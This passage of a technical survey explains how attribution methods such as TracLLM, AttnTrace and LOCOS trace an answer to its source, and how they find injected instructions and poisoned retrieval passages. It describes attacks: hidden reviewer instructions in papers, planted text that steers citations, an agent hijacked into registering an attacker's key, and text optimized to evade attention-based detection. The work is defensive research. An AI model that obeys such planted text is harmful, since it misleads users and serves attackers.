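
AT2 learns coefficients without determining what each head does. Other researchers look for "retrieval heads," which carry information from the context to the answer. They usually test for these by placing a short statement, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asking the model a question about the needle. A head scores well if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same token that the model generates.

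This test finds heads that copy words. But an answer often uses different words from the passage behind it, as Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, point out. Their method, LOCOS, measures what a head adds to the answer as well as where it attends. For answer token $y$ and context token $i$, a head's contribution is

$$\phi_i = \alpha_i \; u_y^{\top} W_O v_i$$

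Here $v_i$ is the value of token $i$, the matrix $W_O$ converts it into the head's output, and $u_y$ is the direction in the model's internal representation that makes token $y$ more likely. The product is the head's direct contribution to the raw score from which the model calculates the probability of $y$. Researchers call this score a logit too, but it differs from the log-odds that ContextCite predicts.

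In the paper's illustration, the answer is the name "Yuki" and two heads attend to the words "Eiffel Tower". Ranking the heads by attention would put the wrong one first, because the head that gives these words a weight of 0.30 contributes almost nothing towards "Yuki", while the head that gives them 0.08 contributes 1.3.

LOCOS adds up a head's contributions from the needle and subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. This lowers the scores of heads that favour the answer wherever they attend. Gema and colleagues then disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their queries with a fixed average, and measured how well the model's answers matched the correct ones on 800 new questions. The contexts had 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the questions shared few or no words with the needle.

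| Heads disabled in Qwen3-8B | Match with the correct answers (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| 50 chosen by the copying test, on the same kind of question | 0.337 |
| 50 chosen by the copying test, on its usual questions | 0.292 |
| 50 chosen by attention to the needle compared with other text | 0.148 |
| 50 chosen by LOCOS | 0.000 |

Fifty heads are about 4% of the model's total. Disabling random heads made little difference. The model could still recall facts from training and do simple arithmetic without the LOCOS heads, which suggests that these heads mainly carry information from the context.

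Attention alone accounts for more than half of the improvement over the copying test on the same kind of question. On two of the six models tested, choosing heads by attention worked about as well as LOCOS, and on Gemma-3-27B it worked better when the researchers disabled 20 or 50 heads. Measuring a head's output is therefore an advantage on only some models.

The results on other tasks were also mixed. Disabling the 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B cut accuracy on MuSiQue from 0.55 to 0.08. But in the two Gemma models and OLMo-3.1-32B, disabling the heads chosen by the copying test lowered MuSiQue accuracy more than disabling the LOCOS heads did.

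LOCOS ranks heads and does not score passages, but summing $\phi_i$ over a passage's tokens would give a number for each head and passage, which AT2 could use in place of attention weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that more accurate attribution may require features beyond attention, but whether this sum would help is untested.

### Citations from a single head

*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, uses a single retrieval head to add citations to an answer. To choose the head, the method takes 200 answers and uses a separate model to match each clause to the sentence in the source documents that is closest in meaning. A head gains points for attending to the matching sentence and loses points for attending sharply to one sentence when the clause has no good match.

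The model then answers questions without instructions to cite. For each clause, the method adds up the chosen head's weights on each source sentence and rescales the totals to sum to 1. It cites the sentence with the largest share and any other sentence whose share is more than half as large.

It can also decline to cite anything. The rule takes a sentence's share $A_j$ and subtracts a measure of how widely the head spreads its attention over the $M$ sentences:

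$$\psi_j = A_j - \frac{-\sum_{k} A_k \log A_k}{\log M}$$

The fraction is 0 if all the attention falls on one sentence and 1 if it is spread evenly. The method cites nothing if the highest value is −0.7 or less. With 100 sentences, a clause gets a citation if one sentence has more than about a fifth of the attention and the rest is spread evenly, so the rule is fairly permissive.

On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark for citations in long documents, the method had an average citation F1 of 82.7 to 86.4 across four models. Matching clauses to sentences by meaning gave at most 68.2. LongCite-8B, a model trained to write its own citations, scored 72.0 with those citations and 86.4 when the method used its attention instead. Using more heads made the results worse. On Qwen2.5-7B, F1 fell from 82.7 with one head to 81.2 with ten.

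The gains are large, but GPT-4o judged the citations by whether the cited sentences support the answer. The submission describes its citations as a record of the evidence the model used, yet it never removes a cited sentence to see whether the answer changes. Its method for choosing the head also favours sentences that support the answer, because it rewards attention to sentences that resemble the answer. The limitations section is about a different project, on merging fine-tuned models, which is another reason to wait for an independent replication.

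### Documents with images

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) extends the approach to long documents that contain both text and images. It chooses heads using 90 labelled questions, 30 each with evidence in text, in an image and in both. For each question, it runs the model once on the original document and once with the evidence replaced by material of the same size from another document, so every other token keeps its position. A head scores high if its attention to the evidence's position falls when the evidence is replaced, which excludes heads that attend there regardless of content. The paper calls this causal mediation analysis, but the test measures how the evidence affects attention and does not establish that the head affects the answer.

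The method uses the same 90 questions to set separate cutoffs for text and images. To attribute a new answer, it runs the model once over the document, question and answer, and averages the chosen heads' attention over each image and each short stretch of text. It cites every item that scores above its cutoff. If none does, it cites the item with the highest score, so it can never report that an answer has no source in the document.

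On 608 test questions, the method's F1 was more than 20% higher than that achieved by prompting the same model, Qwen3-VL-30B, to name its evidence. According to the paper, the method matched GPT-5.4 overall and was better at identifying images. It took 2.2 seconds per answer, compared with 15.7 for prompting, and its peak memory use was 63 gigabytes instead of 78. The F1 scores also measure support, because a language model wrote each question from a chosen passage or image, and an attribution counted as correct if it identified that material.

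Other researchers use attention weights to find planted text and to detect claims that the context does not support.

### Access to the model

All these methods need access to the model's internals. AT2 requires attention weights or the internal states used to calculate them, and its training also requires masking and token probabilities. After selecting heads, the two citation methods need only those heads' attention weights. LOCOS also needs the values and output matrices.

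Anyone who runs an open model can get these, although often only by changing the software. A customer who uses a closed model through an online service usually cannot. ContextCite needs only the probability of a fixed answer, but some services do not provide that either. The customer could apply AT2 to an open model as a proxy, as with AttriBoT, but the scores would then describe the open model's attention.

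## TracLLM: searching a long context for injected or poisoned text

A wrong answer can come from text that an attacker planted in the context. Even after a user or a fact-checking program flags the error, the developer still has to find the planted text among hundreds of passages. Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM for this task and presented it at USENIX Security 2025. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, classifies it as a traceback defence, which begins after a harmful answer has appeared.

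The same search can find text that misled a model by accident. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because its context included a joke from a Reddit discussion. Wang and colleagues ran TracLLM on 303 comments from that discussion, using Llama-3.1-8B in place of Google's model, and TracLLM ranked the joke first. A search for the word "glue" would probably have found it too, so this case is weak evidence of how well the method works.

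### Planted text as ground truth

For ordinary answers, nobody knows for certain which passage the model relied on. When Wang and colleagues ran TracLLM on answers to Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini judged that the top-ranked passage supported the answer in 77% of cases. In the other 23%, either the search failed or the model relied on something that did not support its answer, and the experiment cannot show which. Researchers who plant the text themselves know where it is, so they can test an attribution method without human annotators and without treating leave-one-out results as ground truth.

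The main tests used two kinds of attack. In the first, an injected instruction told the model to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question. Wang and colleagues inserted it five times at random positions in each of 100 documents from MuSiQue, from NarrativeQA (long stories), and from QMSum (meeting transcripts). The documents averaged between 10,600 and 18,400 words, depending on the dataset, and the researchers split them into 100-word passages.

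In the second attack, Wang and colleagues poisoned a database of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts by adding, for each question, five passages that promoted a false answer. The system then retrieved 50 texts to answer the question, usually including the poisoned ones.

Every method had to flag five passages. Precision is the share of flagged passages that were planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method flagged. An injected instruction sometimes crosses the boundary between two passages, in which case both count as planted. The reported scores imply about six planted passages per MuSiQue document, so flagging only five limits even a perfect method to a recall of about 0.82.

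### Narrowing the context by halves

TracLLM searches for the $K$ passages that contributed most to the answer. Wang and colleagues usually set $K$ to 5.

1. Cut the context in half, then cut the halves in half, and so on until there are more than $K$ groups.
2. Score each group for its contribution to the answer.
3. Keep the $K$ groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Halve each remaining group and return to step 2. Stop when the $K$ remaining groups have one passage each.

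With 128 passages, the search begins with eight groups of 16. It keeps five groups, which leaves 80 passages, and splits these into ten groups of 8. The next three rounds each have ten groups, first of 4 passages, then 2, then 1. The search therefore scores 48 groups in five rounds.

AttriBoT also scores groups first, but it may discard every copy of a planted passage if the copies fall into several groups. TracLLM can use any scoring method, including the Shapley value, which still gives credit to each of those groups. TracLLM also leaves discarded groups out of the context in later rounds, which shortens the forward passes.

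If the evaluator estimates Shapley values from $e$ random orderings, the number of forward passes grows as $O(Ke \log n)$ for the search and $O(en)$ for scoring all $n$ passages directly. With 20 orderings, the search in the example takes 866 forward passes instead of 2,542. It reduces the amount of text processed even more, because most of its forward passes are short. Counting repeats, the model processes about 22,700 passages in the search and about 162,700 in the direct method, roughly seven times as many.

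Doubling the length of the context doubles the text the search has to process, but quadruples it for the direct method. Wang and colleagues estimated that computing Shapley values directly took 18 times as long as the search on a context of 40,000 words.

### Averaging only the largest gains

Wang and colleagues argue that many of the orderings used to compute a Shapley value are uninformative. In the example about who is taller, half the orderings show no gain for a given passage, which lowers its value from 0.8 to 0.4. TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of the gains, or four out of 20. Each of the two passages would then almost certainly score 0.8.

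This also helps with duplicates. In the release-date example, each of the five pages comes first in about four of 20 orderings. A page that comes first in at least four would score 0.8, instead of its Shapley value of 0.16.

The new scores no longer add up to the total effect, so they are unsuitable for dividing credit among passages. They may also favour passages with noisy effects, because if a passage's gains fluctuate randomly around zero, the average of the four largest will still be positive. In practice, the change improved precision and recall slightly on MuSiQue, and raised them from 0.78 to as much as 0.90 in a test with five poisoned passages on Natural Questions.

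### Combining three scoring methods

The full version of TracLLM runs the search three times, once each with the single-passage test, leave-one-out and Shapley values. Each search returns $K$ passages with scores and gives every other passage zero. TracLLM then doubles the leave-one-out score, which tends to be smaller, and takes the highest of a passage's three scores as its final score. A planted passage can therefore rank high even if only one of the three methods detects it. No single method was best in every test on MuSiQue, and the combination did about as well as the best one or better.

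However, two of the three scores, leave-one-out and Shapley, are changes in probability, while the single-passage score is the probability itself. This difference hardly matters when the answer is a planted falsehood, because without an attack the model never gave the chosen wrong answers on the long documents and gave them for only 5% to 17% of the database questions. But if the model already knew the answer, every passage could get a high single-passage score, hiding differences in the other two scores. Wang and colleagues left a comparison with the no-context baseline for future work.

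### The guarantee and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible passage under certain conditions. Let $T^*$ be the set of passages that led to the answer. The proof covers two cases:

- the model gives the answer if all the passages in $T^*$ are present, and otherwise does not;
- the model gives the answer if at least one passage in $T^*$ is present, and otherwise does not.

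The proof also requires $K$ to be at least the number of passages in $T^*$. The scores must be exact Shapley values, with a payoff of 1 when the model gives the answer and 0 when it does not.

A group with no passage from $T^*$ scores zero because adding it never changes the payoff. Any other group scores above zero because adding it changes the payoff in some orderings, such as when it comes last in the first case or first in the second. At most $K$ groups contain passages from $T^*$, so each round keeps all of them.

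The version that Wang and colleagues tested departs from these conditions by using probabilities instead of a payoff of 0 or 1 and by sampling 20 orderings. Sampling alone does little harm. For five interchangeable copies in separate groups, the chance that a given copy never comes first falls from 11% with ten orderings to about 1% with 20.

The assumption about the model's behaviour is more restrictive. If a legitimate passage sometimes causes the model to ignore a planted one, the planted passage produces the wrong answer in some contexts but not in others, and neither case applies. Wang and colleagues conclude that attackers would find it hard to plant text that both works and escapes the search. They support this with results on 13 existing attacks, but report no test of an attack designed to evade TracLLM.

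### Choosing how many passages to flag

A developer investigating a real attack does not know how many passages the attacker planted. If $K$ is too high, the search also flags legitimate passages. If $K$ is too low, the effect depends on the attack. When each planted passage is enough by itself to produce the attacker's answer, the search can still return five of them, and the developer can delete these and search again. Wang and colleagues tested this with ten injected instructions per document, repeating the search until the answer changed. This took 2.11 runs on average, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.80.

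Repeating the search may not help if an attack needs more than $K$ passages together. Once the search discards one of them, the wrong answer becomes unlikely whatever else is present, so the remaining passages have almost no measurable effect in later rounds.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) replaces the fixed number with a threshold that adapts to the scores. Its method, RAGOrigin, first narrows the whole database to a few dozen candidate texts. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to locate the planted characters within a passage, which would let a developer remove the false text and keep the rest.

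### Results with five planted copies

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset of each kind. On Natural Questions, precision and recall were equal.

| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue recall | Seconds | Natural Questions precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |
| Single-passage test | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
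| Shapley value, 5 or 10 orderings | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| Self-citation | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 8.8 | 0.11 | 1.7 |

The gradient method did no better than chance, since flagging passages at random would give a precision of about 0.05 on MuSiQue and 0.10 on Natural Questions. Leave-one-out did little better on either dataset, because removing one planted copy leaves four others. On the other two databases, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, TracLLM reached precisions of 0.80 and 0.78, compared with 0.77 and 0.75 for the single-passage test.

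Wang and colleagues limited the Shapley method to 5 orderings on MuSiQue and 10 on Natural Questions so that it would take about as long as TracLLM. With 20 orderings, the Shapley method's precision on MuSiQue rose to 0.95, but it took 1,876 seconds. TracLLM's search is therefore faster than computing Shapley values, but not more accurate.

Comparing the meaning of each passage with that of the answer gave a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.61 on MuSiQue, almost the same as ContextCite with 500 removals. This probably works because the injected instruction contains the wrong answer that the model repeats. The main test was therefore fairly easy, since an attacker could leave the answer out of some of the planted text.

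Removing the flagged passages usually stopped the attack. With three injected copies, the share of MuSiQue questions that got the attacker's answer fell from 77% to 3%. With three poisoned passages, the share on HotpotQA fell from 68% to 19%, close to the 17% without an attack. TracLLM also worked on a healthcare agent that consults a memory of 50 past cases. Attackers had planted three of these cases to make the agent delete data, and removing five flagged cases cut the strongest attack's success rate from 93% to zero.

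TracLLM took 6 to 11 minutes per answer on the long documents, which is acceptable for investigating an attack but too slow for checking every answer. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) later reduced this to about ten seconds by using attention weights.

### Asking a model to cite the planted text

In the self-citation test, the model receives the context, the question and the answer, and lists five passages as the most important to the answer. Llama-3.1-8B did this reasonably well for poisoned passages, which look like ordinary evidence, but badly for injected instructions.

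GPT-4o, a stronger model, did better. It reached a precision of 0.74 on MuSiQue and 0.88 on Natural Questions, and on HotpotQA it beat TracLLM by 0.88 to 0.80. But an attacker can plant text that interferes with the citations. When Wang and colleagues added to each poisoned text a request not to cite the passage, GPT-4o's precision on Natural Questions fell to 0.50. For the injected instructions, they asked the model to cite the passage under a false number, which lowered precision on MuSiQue to 0.56.

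An investigator who asks a model for citations must therefore give it the same text that may already have misled a model. The single-passage test and TracLLM also process the planted text, but they measure the probability of a fixed answer and do not rely on the model's statements about its sources.

### Models that do not provide probabilities

Some online services return only text, not probabilities. For these, Wang and colleagues have the model answer again from each reduced context and compare the new answer with the original using BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words. They use this score in place of the probability.

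The TracLLM paper tested the method on GPT-4o-mini with three copies of the injected text in each MuSiQue document. Precision was 0.66 and recall 0.90, about the same as for five open models, whose recall ranged from 0.82 to 0.88. Removing the flagged passages reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to zero.

This version has to generate an answer for each test instead of scoring a fixed one in a single pass. BLEU compares wording, so it can give a low score to an answer that means the same thing in different words. This problem should matter less for a short planted answer than for a summary.

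### What the search adds to the single-passage test

In the main experiments, the single-passage test matched TracLLM or did almost as well, in about a hundredth of the time. Each planted copy could produce the wrong answer by itself, which is the case the single-passage test handles best. Wang and colleagues argue that TracLLM is better when an attacker plants fewer passages or when the passages work only in combination.

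Their results for different numbers of planted copies, averaged over three datasets for each attack, support the first claim:

| Copies | Injected instructions: single-passage recall | Injected instructions: TracLLM recall | Poisoned passages: single-passage recall | Poisoned passages: TracLLM recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

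Some of the difference for injected instructions may arise because passage boundaries cut some copies in two, and neither half is likely to work alone. This does not explain the similar difference for poisoned passages, which the system retrieves whole. Wang and colleagues suspect that TracLLM does better because it measures each passage's effect alongside other passages.

The TracLLM paper tests combinations of passages by planting two in each context. One contained the wrong answer under a harmless description, and the other contained an instruction to answer with whatever fitted that description. GPT-4o-mini gave the wrong answer in 65% of cases when the passages were injected into MuSiQue documents, and in 75% when they were in the Natural Questions database.

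| Two passages that work only together | Single-passage precision | Single-passage recall | TracLLM precision | TracLLM recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected into MuSiQue documents | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| In the Natural Questions database | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

TracLLM found almost all the planted passages, while the single-passage test missed most of them. TracLLM's precision looks low only because it had to flag five passages when the attacker had planted two.

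This comparison is strong evidence that the single-passage test is not enough, but weaker evidence for the search, because it omits leave-one-out, which can detect passages that work only together. Running both tests with Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue documents takes about 196 seconds, half as long as TracLLM, and together they should detect repeated passages and simple combinations.

The search has a clearer advantage when an attacker repeats both parts of a combination. Suppose there are two copies of each part, and the wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 if at least one copy of each is present and 0.1 otherwise. Every passage scores zero on leave-one-out and no better than an empty context on the single-passage test, but each has a Shapley value of 0.2. Wang and colleagues tried repeating instructions that were split across two neighbouring passages, but reported only averages that include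 other kinds of attack.

In most investigations, it would make sense to start with the single-passage test, remove the passages it flags and check whether the wrong answer persists. If it does, the developer can run TracLLM on the remaining text.

### Why ContextCite did better in its own test

Cohen-Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. The appendix gives separate results for three sets of attacks, some of which used strings of characters optimized by a computer to control the model:

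| Model and type of attack | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, handwritten instructions | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, optimized strings | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, instructions inside an optimized string | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

The combined result is about 95%, but both sets on Phi-3-mini fall below that. The total is high mainly because the Llama set has about two thirds of the cases. The 22 optimized strings are also a very selective sample, since they were the only successes in 1,000 attempts.

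These tests were easier for ContextCite than those of Wang and colleagues, mainly because each context had only one planted text. A few dozen removals are enough to show the effect of a single planted sentence clearly. With five copies, ContextCite has its usual difficulty with repeated evidence, and even 500 removals would delete all five at once only about 16 times.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also scored more leniently, counting a success whenever the planted sentence ranked first. A method that ranked one planted passage first and four harmless ones after it would score 100% by that rule, but have a precision of only 0.20 in the tests of Wang and colleagues. The contexts for Llama-3-8B were also shorter, because that model can process only 8,192 tokens. Wang and colleagues did not report how ContextCite performs on a long document with one injected instruction, which would have been the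 closest comparison.

Some of ContextCite's errors came from attacks that changed only part of the answer. In one case, an injected instruction made Phi-3-mini name the wrong billiards discipline in an otherwise ordinary description of a player. ContextCite scored the whole answer, most of which came from the legitimate text, and ranked the instruction second or third. Scoring only the false statement might have ranked the instruction first.

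Another apparent error shows a weakness of using planted text as ground truth. Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake in New York that contained a planted string optimized to cause a refusal. ContextCite instead gave the highest score to one of the article's original sentences, about the death of a Vietnam War protester. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the model refused even without the planted string, so ContextCite had probably identified the real cause.

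## AttnTrace: finding injected text from attention weights

TracLLM takes minutes to trace one answer because it runs the model on hundreds of altered contexts. AttnTrace does this in about 6 to 44 seconds by using attention weights. Wang and colleagues released it in August 2025, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted it for 2026. AttnTrace averages over all attention heads, whereas AT2 learns which ones to rely on, and it corrects two faults in the plain average.

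### Why a plain average misses planted text

Plain averaging scores a passage by the mean attention weight from the answer's tokens to the passage's tokens, over all heads and layers. Wang and colleagues noticed that a passage's weight tends to be concentrated on a few tokens, often full stops. They suspect that the model uses these tokens to gather information about the surrounding sentence. The weights on the other tokens are mostly noise, so averaging over the whole passage dilutes the signal.

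The other fault appears when several passages prompt the same answer. Each head's attention weights sum to 1, so five copies of an injected instruction may get a fifth each. A harmless passage that draws attention from an unrelated head can then outscore every copy.

### Top tokens and random subsets

With its default settings, AttnTrace works as follows:

1. Pick a random 40% of the passages, and run the model on the user's instruction, these passages and the original answer.
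2. For each token in the passages, average the attention it receives from the answer's tokens over all heads and layers.
3. Score each passage by the mean of its five highest token averages.
4. Repeat this for 30 random subsets and average the scores.

If $A_i(S)$ is the average attention on token $i$ when the context contains only the subset $S$, and $R_s$ is the set of the $K$ most-attended tokens in passage $s$, the score from one subset is

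$$e(S, s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in R_s} A_i(S)$$

and the final score over $B$ subsets is

$$\tau(s) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b \,:\, s \in S_b} e(S_b, s)$$

The first technique can change which passage ranks first. For example, a planted passage of ten tokens might have two with a weight of 0.05 and eight with 0.001, while all ten tokens in a harmless passage have 0.015. The harmless passage ranks first if all ten weights are averaged, by 0.015 to 0.011, but the planted passage ranks first if only the two highest are averaged ($K = 2$), by 0.05 to 0.015.

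For the second technique, suppose a context has five planted copies and five harmless passages, and the model has two heads. Head 1 divides its weight equally among whatever copies are present. Head 2 gives 0.4 of its weight to one harmless passage, H, and the rest to the question. To keep the arithmetic simple, each passage has only one token that attracts attention, and $K = 1$.

| | Each planted copy | Passage H |
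|---|---|---|
| Head 1, full context | 0.20 | 0 |
| Head 2, full context | 0 | 0.40 |
| Average of both heads, full context | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average of both heads, over subsets of four passages that include it | 0.24 | 0.20 |

A subset of four passages contains two copies on average. Some subsets contain only one, and that copy gets all of head 1's weight. The copies end up ranked above H because H didn't share head 2's weight with any other passage, so removing passages doesn't increase H's weight.

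The formula divides by the total number of subsets, so a passage that happens to appear in more of them gets a higher score. With the default settings, each passage appears in 12 subsets on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Chance can therefore easily shift a score by a fifth. This should matter only when planted and harmless passages score about the same.

### The theoretical argument

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much attention any one token can get when $m$ tokens in the context can all prompt the answer. If $\alpha_{\max}$ is the largest weight among these tokens,

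$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\exp\left(-\|q\|\sqrt{2m\,\lambda_{\max}/d}\right)}$$

Here $q$ is the query of the answer's first token, $d$ is the number of values in each key, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the $m$ keys, which measures how much the keys differ. The proof bounds the largest weight by the gap between the tokens' raw scores, that gap by the variance of the scores, and the variance by the spread of the keys.

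If all the keys are identical, $\lambda_{\max}$ is zero and the limit is $1/m$. Five identical tokens can then get at most 0.2 each.

The argument covers a single head and the first token of the answer, and it depends on the keys being very similar. If the keys differ by a fixed amount, adding more tokens eventually raises the limit. For example, when $\|q\|\sqrt{2\lambda_{\max}/d} = 1$, the limit falls from 0.80 for two tokens to 0.70 for five, but rises to 0.96 for fifty.

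The proof also does not cover harmless passages. Within one head, the ratio of two tokens' weights depends only on how well each key matches the query. Removing other passages therefore raises both weights by the same factor, as long as the keys stay the same. Any improvement in the ranking must come from combining several heads, as in the example above, or from keys that change when the preceding text does.

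The measurements are more convincing. As the researchers added poisoned passages to HotpotQA contexts of fixed total length, the largest weight on a poisoned token fell steadily. With ten poisoned passages, AttnTrace separated them from the harmless ones more clearly than the plain average did. On MuSiQue, precision and recall rose and then fell as the researchers increased the share of passages in each subset. Values of $K$ between 5 and 10 worked best.

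### Results against TracLLM and other methods

The main tests reused TracLLM's set-up, with five injected instructions in each MuSiQue document and five poisoned passages for each HotpotQA question. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. RAGOrigin is the method from *Who Taught the Lie?*

| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue recall | Seconds | HotpotQA precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
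| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| RAGOrigin | 0.99 | 0.81 | 9.2 | 0.97 | 4.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| Single-passage test | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Plain average | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

AttnTrace is far faster than TracLLM on both datasets, but it is more accurate mainly on poisoned passages. Both methods had a precision of 0.96 on the long stories of NarrativeQA. With Qwen-2-7B, AttnTrace scored 0.93 on MuSiQue and TracLLM scored 0.94, while on HotpotQA AttnTrace scored 0.99 and TracLLM scored 0.89.

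With Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 did worse than the plain average on all three databases of poisoned passages. Wang and colleagues suggest that AT2's learned coefficients did not transfer well to this task.

RAGOrigin matched or beat AttnTrace on all six datasets and ran in roughly a third to two thirds of the time. But RAGOrigin scores each passage independently, so it does badly when an answer depends on several passages. Wang and colleagues tested this by splitting an injected instruction into four parts and scattering them through a document. On MuSiQue, AttnTrace had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.87, compared with 0.33 and 0.37 for RAGOrigin. Current models largely resist this kind of attack, so the researchers had to leave out the user's instruction to make it work.

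When two planted passages worked only in combination, AttnTrace found 98% of the planted text in MuSiQue documents in 21 seconds. TracLLM also found 98% but took 389 seconds.

For closed models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as a proxy. With three injected copies per MuSiQue document, recall ranged from 0.87 to 0.93 across twelve open and closed models. Removing the five flagged passages cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. A proxy works well here probably because an explicit instruction to give a certain answer attracts attention in most models. The results are weaker evidence about ordinary answers, for which different models may rely on different passages.

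The 30 subsets together contain as much text as 12 full contexts, so AttnTrace takes about ten times as long as the plain average. Using subsets reduces memory use, because the model never processes the whole context at once. For a context of 30,000 tokens, peak memory fell from 74.8 to 39.9 gigabytes. The model can process the subsets in parallel, at about a second each.

### A test against an informed attacker

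Wang and colleagues also optimized planted text to produce a false answer while attracting as little attention as possible. To make this easier, they used the attention weights from only one layer. The optimized text still caused the false answer in 94% to 98% of cases, and AttnTrace ranked it first every time. Harmless passages attracted less than a third as much attention as the planted text. The test used only 50 questions, with one planted passage among ten clean documents, so a more capable attacker might still evade the method.

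### Locating suspect passages before detection

Many systems use a separate detector to check incoming text for injected instructions. Detectors developed on short prompts can fail on long documents, where the instruction is a tiny fraction of the text. Wang and colleagues propose attribution before detection, in which AttnTrace finds the passages that contributed most to the answer and the detector checks only those.

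*AttnTrace* tests this with two detectors. DataSentinel uses a language model to recognise injected instructions. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues) uses a "distraction effect", in which certain attention heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. The test used MuSiQue documents with three copies of the injected text, and the detector received the top three passages. The ranges cover six types of attack.

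| Detector | False alarms, whole context | False alarms, top three passages | Missed attacks, whole context | Missed attacks, top three passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 100% | 6% | 0% | 0–21% |
| Attention Tracker | 13% | 6% | 0–64% | 0–21% |

DataSentinel flagged every document when given whole contexts, so it missed nothing but was useless. Attention Tracker already worked almost perfectly against four of the six attacks. For the other two, its miss rate fell from 64% to 21% and from 57% to 16%.

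A false-alarm rate of 6% is still high for routine use. If one document in a thousand contains an attack, the detector would raise about 60 false alarms for each real attack. The method also needs an answer to trace, so it cannot screen a document before the model processes it.

*PromptLocate* (2025) uses a detector to search for the injected text directly, without access to the model that answered. In its own tests, it clearly outperformed the attribution methods and took about 11 seconds per sample, but its timing examples have only 76 and 356 words. When Wang and colleagues applied it to MuSiQue documents, about 1,093 of the 1,173 tokens it flagged were harmless. They suspect the errors came from its detector, which was not trained on long contexts.

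Attention Tracker has also done poorly on the text that AI agents receive from tools, such as an email client or a web browser. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool outputs. Averaged over five models, the chance that the detector rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input was 0.97 on short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo. Guessing would give 0.5.

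One reason may be that the distraction effect is less consistent in agents. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of attention heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention when an AgentDojo attack was present, the opposite of the pattern the detector relies on. A classifier that weighs each head separately reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo, but only 0.62 after training on synthetic prompts. The sample had 51 cases, and Kawasaki and Lee gave the detectors whole tool outputs, so these results do not show whether running attribution before detection would help.

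### Instructions hidden in a paper to sway an AI reviewer

In 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers, using white or tiny text, to get favourable reviews from language models. Human readers would not notice this text, but software that extracts text from a PDF includes it.

Wang and colleagues took one such paper from the internet and asked GPT-4o-mini to review it. The model strongly recommended acceptance. They then divided the paper's 18,350 words into 100-word passages and ran AttnTrace with Llama-3.1-8B as a proxy. This took 36 seconds, and the top-ranked passage contained the hidden instruction, which was to write a positive review, mention no weaknesses and recommend acceptance.

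This is a single case, and the instruction was in capital letters and began with a stock phrase that a text search would find. GPT-4o-mini might have praised the paper without the instruction. Having the model review a copy with the hidden text removed would show how much the instruction changed the verdict.

### Tracing instructions through an agent's actions

An injected instruction can make an agent take several actions, mixed with those the user wanted. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to GitHub. A hidden instruction on the download page makes the agent register the attacker's access key, read emails to verify the account and then clear its working memory. If an investigator notices only the last action, an attribution method might trace it to the web page but would not reveal that the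 attacker's key is still active.

AgentTracer uses a language model to read the reasoning recorded in the agent's log and link each tool call to the item that prompted it, such as the user's request or a web page. It then checks whether the user's request authorized each call's action, target and conditions. Starting from the suspicious call, it follows the unauthorized links backwards until it reaches external content.

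Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with 9,000 ordinary tool calls. It found the exact log line where the injected text entered in 94% of cases and recovered 90% of the attackers' tool calls. In a comparison on 100 attacks, it located the entry point in 94%, while the best rival method did so in 76%. The comparison did not include methods that score passages, such as AttnTrace, so the claim that these cannot reconstruct a chain of actions is argued but not tested.

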